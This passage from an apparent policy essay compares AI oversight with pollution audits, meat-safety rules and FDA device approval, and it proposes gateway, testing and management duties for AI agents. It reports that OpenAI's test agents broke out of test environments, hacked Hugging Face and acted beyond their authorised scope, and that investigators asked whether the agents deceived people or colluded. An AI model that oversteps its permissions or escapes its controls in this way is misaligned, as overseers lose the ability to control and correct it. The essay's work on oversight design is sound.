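Auditors may also have reason not to report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the other half moved to one with four changes:

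- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

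Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than an honest one would have cost. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

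The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Nearly all of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the penalties. The regulator rarely ordered a plant to close or cut off its utilities for a small violation, but it usually did so, or threatened to, when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

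The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The results might have weakened over a longer period, for example if the engineers who repeated the readings had begun colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice.

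### Applying the trial to AI developers

An auditor that an AI developer chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest. The conflict may be more severe because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor that loses one client may struggle to find another. However, Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, though they add that recent US financial history suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

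A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat system by keeping a list of qualified auditors, excluding those with commercial ties to the developer or its rivals, drawing one at random and paying it from a levy on the industry. Learning how a frontier developer works takes time, so assigning an auditor for several years would make more sense than drawing a new one every year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex fields such as financial auditing. But random assignment will achieve little if only two or three organisations have the necessary skills.

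Rechecking is easy to adapt to factual findings. A second team could pull the same logs or repeat an evaluation on the same version of the model, which the developer would have to preserve. It is harder to recheck an opinion that a safety case is good enough, because two honest experts may disagree. Paying auditors more when the second team agrees with them could encourage them to give the conventional answer. A bonus for accuracy should therefore cover only verifiable facts.

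The pollution results also suggest that honest audits change behaviour only if bad findings have consequences. The state laws on frontier AI penalise a developer for ignoring its plan, but not for having a weak one. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had fully followed an inadequate plan, and the developer might face only bad publicity.

### Outside investigators and embedded evaluators

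The METR investigation shows that an unpaid reviewer can still depend on the company. According to noze, the investigators took no payment, but OpenAI controlled their access. Three people worked on its premises for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although the report by Wijk and colleagues lists dates from 26 June. Neither period reaches back to May, when the behaviour emerged. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

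A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while tightly restricting access. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US investigators have after a transport accident, and a law to compel it after serious incidents. The counterargument is that OpenAI did not have to let anybody in, and harsh criticism of a limited review may discourage the next company from allowing one. That is a good reason to make access compulsory, so that the public does not have to rely on a company's goodwill.

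METR has proposed independent investigations that would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. They would also assess whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one could make the basic facts public sooner.

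These investigations start after something has gone wrong. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company over a long period, might notice a problem earlier. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). As of early October, neither company appears to have published who its evaluators are, what they may see or whom they report to. The voluntary White House accord also provides for an external auditor, but an auditor who visits once a year would not be a substitute for an embedded evaluator.

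An evaluator at OpenAI in May could have asked why agents were breaking out of their test environments and whether anyone was responsible for stopping them. But an evaluator who works with a company's engineers every day may come to share their view of what is normal. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. To reduce this danger, someone other than the developer should appoint and pay the evaluators and replace them after a fixed term. Evaluators also need the right to take a serious concern to the regulator without the company's permission. Otherwise, the company could receive a warning in May and still be the only one that knew about it in July.

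## Combining obligations and revising them as technology changes

An auditor may find that a developer follows its plan but that the plan is poor. A legislature can reduce this problem by also requiring a result, which gives the regulator a standard for judging the plan. US meat regulation did this in 1996.

### Hazard plans with Salmonella limits

The Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) required meat and poultry plants to write hazard plans and limited how often their products could contain Salmonella. It states that neither requirement is sufficient by itself. Without a limit, inspectors would have had no objective way to tell whether a plan was good enough. Coglianese and Lazer explain that limits alone would also have been insufficient, because inspectors can test only a few samples and laboratory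 results may come too late.

The agency did not know what level of Salmonella was safe, so it measured how common the bacterium already was in each product and set the limits at those levels. They were 1% of samples for steers and heifers, 7.5% for ground beef and 49.9% for ground turkey. Many plants already did better, so the agency considered the limits achievable. It planned to repeat the surveys and lower the limits as the industry improved.

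A ground-beef plant passed if no more than five of 53 samples contained Salmonella. A plant with exactly the permitted level of contamination would pass about 80% of the time, and one with twice that level would still pass about 17% of the time. The agency therefore withdrew its inspectors only after a plant failed three series of samples in a row. A plant cannot legally sell meat without inspectors. If contamination stayed the same between series, fewer than 1% of plants at the permitted level would lose their inspectors, compared with 56% of plants at twice that level.

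The agency had also proposed a technology-based duty requiring every slaughterhouse to use at least one antimicrobial treatment, such as a hot-water or acid wash. Many commenters objected that a plant with a hazard plan and a Salmonella limit did not need a prescribed method for killing bacteria. The agency agreed and dropped the duty, although it expected many plants to use such treatments anyway. For any combination of duties, a drafter can likewise ask which problems each duty would catch that the others would miss.

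### When the plan and the test disagreed

Supreme Beef Processors, a meat-grinding company, adopted a hazard plan in June 1998. When the agency began testing the company's ground beef that November, 47% of the samples contained Salmonella. In a second series of tests, the figure was 20.8%, though the company said its own tests of matching samples had found only 7.5%. After five weeks of a third series, the agency warned that the plant was failing again. It moved to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued.

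In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. versus United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), a federal appeal court held that the agency had no power to set the Salmonella limit. The statute let the agency act against insanitary conditions in a plant, but Salmonella can arrive in the meat that a grinder buys, and normal cooking kills it. The court did not accept the regulation's inference that a third failure proved insanitary conditions and an inadequate plan.

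The department continued testing, but now used the limit as a reason to examine a plant's food safety plan. A plant that failed two series of tests would face an in-depth review of its food safety systems, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. In April 2025 the department withdrew a proposal for enforceable limits on Salmonella in raw poultry, citing the burden on businesses and consumers, as IBTimes UK's *Nearly 19 Million Eggs Recalled Over Salmonella* (2026) reported. Consumer Reports, which campaigns for stricter rules, says infections from poultry have risen steadily over the past decade.

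A legislature that wants companies to both follow a plan and achieve a result should make the result a separate duty. If the statute requires only the plan, a company that doesn't achieve the result can argue that its plan was sound and a supplier was at fault. AI companies will often be able to make that argument, because many businesses build products on another company's model.

### Three duties for an AI agent

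An AI agent acts outside its authorised scope when it uses a system, takes data or performs an action that nobody has permitted, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026. Meyers and colleagues point out that agents do not fit neatly into the EU AI Act's categories, and that much of the risk depends on how a customer deploys them. The duties below are therefore split between the developer of the model and the operator, the business that runs the agent (the wording and numbers are invented):

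> (1) An operator must connect an agent to other systems only through a gateway that blocks every action not on a written list. The agent must be unable to change the gateway, the list or the gateway's log. (2) In 3,000 test tasks that the regulator keeps secret, a developer's model must not attempt any action outside its list. An attempt counts even if the gateway blocks it. (3) An operator must name someone with authority to stop the agent, find the cause of blocked attempts within three days, and reassess the risks before giving the agent a new tool or permission.

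The first duty is technology-based, the second performance-based and the third process-based. The gateway can stop a single harmful act, which a test cannot do. The test measures how often the model oversteps when it has the opportunity, while a gateway's log may show no violations only because customers have given the agent work with little opportunity to overstep. The management duty covers new tools that were not foreseen when the list and the test were written.

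All three types of obligation are necessary because a model that scores well in testing can still fail many times in use. A model that completes 3,000 test tasks without overstepping probably oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were just under that, an operator running a million tasks a month would see nearly 1,000 attempts to overstep. A gateway that stopped 99% of them would let about ten through, and someone would have to notice those and deal with them.

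How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer observe that an occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed a refrigerator, but that a firm may clean its work surfaces only when an inspector is present. For the gateway, inspectors need to confirm that it was installed properly and then check regularly that it is still running, because an operator could later switch it off.

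| Duty | Who checks | How often | First response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Government inspector, helped by software that tries forbidden actions | Visit before launch and once a year; software every day | Operator suspends the agent until the gateway works |
| Test | Laboratory that the regulator chooses and pays | Before release, every three months and after each change to the model | Release, or any new permission, waits while the regulator reviews the cause |
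| Management | Independent auditor | Once a year, plus staged alarms without notice | Deadline to correct the fault, then a fine |

A failed test should lead to a review before any ban, because a model that oversteps only once in 10,000 tasks would still fail this test about one time in four.

### What happens when the checks disagree

Suppose a model passes the test, but the gateways record 5,000 blocked attempts in a million ordinary tasks. Some of these will be harmless actions that the operators mistakenly left off the list. If 2,000 remain after the operators remove these, the model oversteps in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, at least twice the rate that the test seemed to establish. The regulator should act on the record of ordinary use by freezing the model's permissions and rewriting the test.

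Conversely, a model may fail the test even though its gateways have blocked almost nothing for months. The test may be unrealistic, or customers may not yet have given the agent a task that would lead it to overstep. Operators could continue existing uses while the regulator investigates, because the gateways still provide protection, but they should not give the agent new powers.

An auditor may also find that a company whose agent has an excellent score does not investigate blocked attempts. The company should not be able to cite the score as proof that its management works, because the score covers only the tools the agent had during the test, and the company may add a new one a week later. Following the plan should likewise be no defence if an agent gets past the gateway.

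The main objection to combining duties is the burden on operators. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a regulator who adds required technologies and results to a management duty may remove the flexibility that made the duty attractive. An operator with a safer method than a gateway would need permission to use it, and a small business might pay three sets of inspectors for an agent that only books meetings. The law could limit the full combination to agents that can spend money, change software or access other people's systems, and require only the gateway for the rest.

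### How quickly a test ages

Tests of AI ability have become outdated quickly. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems checked by people, in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. If a law had required a score of 90% on this test, a model could have failed despite solving every problem correctly, or passed by memorising the expected answers.

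FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, lasted an even shorter time. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI model had managed before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable because the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI published the corrected set in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

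Both tests measure ability, so they do not show how long a safety limit would last. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4. It would have covered no models at first and the best one 14 months later. If models at that level are dangerous, the rule would have worked as intended, and would have become useless only for distinguishing between leading models.

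A limit on failures, such as the one for agents, becomes outdated differently. If every model passes, the test may be too easy, or developers may have solved the problem. The regulator can tell which by comparing test results with the gateways' records. The test can still become outdated if developers train on similar tasks or agents gain tools the tasks don't involve. No one appears to have measured how long such safety tests remain useful, but the two ability tests suggest that a regulator should review its questions at least once a year.

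When a regulator replaces a test, a model might score better only because the new questions are easier. The regulator could run both tests on the same few models before retiring the old one. If those models overstep twice as often on the new tasks, the regulator knows that part of any difference between old and new scores comes from the change of test.

The limit itself may also need to change. A regulator could copy the meat agency and require every developer to do at least as well as the current average, then measure the average again each year. The regulator would then not need to know what is safe. But an average can be bad, as it was for ground turkey, and with only a few frontier developers, one company's results could shift the average considerably. A developer might also hold back an improvement that would tighten its own limit the following year.

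### Four ways to revise a rule

A legislature can leave the details of a rule to a standards body or a regulator, make them expire, or let companies obtain approval in advance for changes they expect to make. Some known cases suggest how long each takes:

| Method | How long it has taken | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards outside the statute | The European Commission requested AI standards in May 2023 for April 2025; after delays, the standards bodies aimed for late 2026 | Companies' experts may decide how much risk the public bears |
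| Rules by a regulator or under delegated powers | The US meat rule took nearly 18 months from proposal to final text; EU lawmakers have three to six months to object to a delegated act, after the Commission has drafted it | A test may be out of date before the rule applies |
| Expiry dates | Whatever period the law sets; ten years for a US law on sharing information about cyberattacks | Protection may end because nobody renewed it |
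| Advance approval of planned changes | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide most common device applications in 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the company; covered changes then need no new application | It covers only changes that the company can foresee |

Standards bodies have the technical knowledge that legislators lack, but in Europe their delays helped to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) also object that many questions about AI, such as how much safety to give up for faster innovation, are choices between values, and that industry committees do not answer to voters. A legislature can reduce this problem by setting the permitted failure rate itself and leaving the standards body to decide only how to measure it.

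Delegated powers keep the decision with public officials. Under the AI Act, they let the Commission change the compute threshold above which a general-purpose model faces the strictest duties. It may need to do so soon. Meyers and colleagues warn that the threshold could quickly become a poor proxy for risk, because developers can make a small model more capable with less computation by training it on a larger model's output.

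The American meat rule shows why public rule-making is slow. The agency accepted comments for 245 days and held briefings, a hearing and scientific conferences. Large plants then had another 18 months to comply, and the smallest had three and a half years. If a regulator had proposed a rule naming SWE-bench Verified on the day that test was released, the rule could have become final just as OpenAI was abandoning the test. But consultation improved the meat rule, because comments persuaded the agency to drop the compulsory treatments. A sensible compromise is to consult at length on the duty and the limit, but let the regulator replace individual test questions without consultation.

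An expiry date prompts a legislature to review a rule, but the legislature may miss the date. A US law that protected companies that shared information about cyberattack threats lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. If an AI safety duty simply ends on its expiry date, a developer that dislikes it has reason to delay the replacement. If a stricter duty takes effect instead, such as a ban on giving agents new permissions, the developer has reason to help the regulator finish the new rule on time.

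The FDA's scheme for medical devices that use AI is a model for regulating products that change often. When a company applies to market a device, it can include a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes in brain scans might retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as the software still detects at least the share of strokes stated in the plan. Congress gave the scheme an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI software two years later.

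The agent rule could work the same way. A developer might get approval to update its model every month, as long as each version passed the 3,000-task test with fresh tasks. Approval for an agent that reads calendars would not cover a version that makes payments. Officials would not have to review routine updates, but the plan could not cover abilities the developer did not foresee.

### Principles first, rules later

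*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators change how specific their rules are over time. It contrasts a high-level principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a specific rule, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities following a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce than principles but become outdated quickly. Principles suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would best serve its aim.

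"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends starting mainly with principles, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers comply, while governments urgently build up their own expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time. The paper treats the choice between principles and specific rules as a matter of degree that can differ between requirements, and accepts that some requirements could be specific from the start.

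The proposal depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change rapidly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
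- Frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues write that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. The sixth is the most doubtful. An official who knows too little to write a good test may also know too little to recognise a bad safety plan, and US meat inspectors struggled for years with plans for a much simpler product. Schuett and colleagues can reply that judging a plan is still easier than writing a test, because the developer has to explain its plan and the official can ask outside experts to look for flaws in it. That is plausible, but only if the official has access to the model and enough staff to use that access. Principles without close oversight would leave developers to interpret their own duties.

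The seventh assumption is reasonable for a frontier developer with a large legal department, but not for a dental practice that uses an agent to book appointments. The practice would do better with a specific rule on which gateway to install. In the agent example, operators could therefore have a specific rule from the first day, while developers begin with a general duty to keep their models within scope.

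Before enforcing its limits, the meat agency planned to take about 250 samples from each of the main slaughterhouses over a year and give each plant its results. An AI regulator could move from a principle to a number in a similar way, by running the 3,000-task test for a year without penalties, publishing the results and then setting the limit. It would have real figures to base the limit on, and developers would know how far they had to improve.

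A gradual plan may never reach its later stage. Developers used to a vague duty may lobby against a precise one, and an official can always say that the science is not ready. A statute could require the regulator to report every year on each principle and either propose a specific rule or explain what it still needs to learn.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose that private companies write and update the detailed rules. The government would set the outcome, either as a measurement, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents. It would license private regulators that could show their methods achieved that outcome. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, whereas California's SB 813 would have made certification voluntary. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic,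 and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI when they published the proposal.

A private regulator could write requirements, monitor its clients and penalise violations. For banks, it might build software that automatically samples transactions and audits the banks' AI. Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to develop such tools, while competition would reward private regulators for doing so. A private regulator could also work in many countries, obtaining a licence from each and adjusting its service to local requirements. The government imposes a performance-based duty on the private regulator, which may then choose any of the three types of obligation for its clients. The private regulator could replace an outdated test in days, without waiting for a legislature or a standards committee.

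An AI company that can choose its regulator may pick the most lenient one, and stricter regulators will then lose business until they relax their rules. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive to please the factories that chose and paid them. Coglianese and Lazer point out that when certifiers are private, the government has to find out both whether a company broke the rules and whether the certifier should have noticed.

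Supporters can answer that the government would withdraw the licence of a private regulator whose clients missed the required outcome. This threat is credible if failures are frequent and visible. If a regulator of AI agents were lenient, its clients' models would overstep more often than other models, and this would soon be visible in the gateways' logs.

The threat is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Suppose lenient supervision gave a private regulator's clients a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. The regulator would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and it could use those years to take clients from stricter rivals. For a hazard such as biological weapons, the government would have to inspect the private regulator's methods as well as its results, and that would require much of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

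There are also few frontier developers, so a private regulator with three clients could lose a third of its business by refusing to approve one model. The government could assign regulators to developers and fix their fees, as Gujarat did with auditors, but that would also remove much of the competition the proposal relies on. The government could preserve some competition by giving more clients to the regulators that found the most genuine faults. Hadfield and Clark themselves do not expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances.
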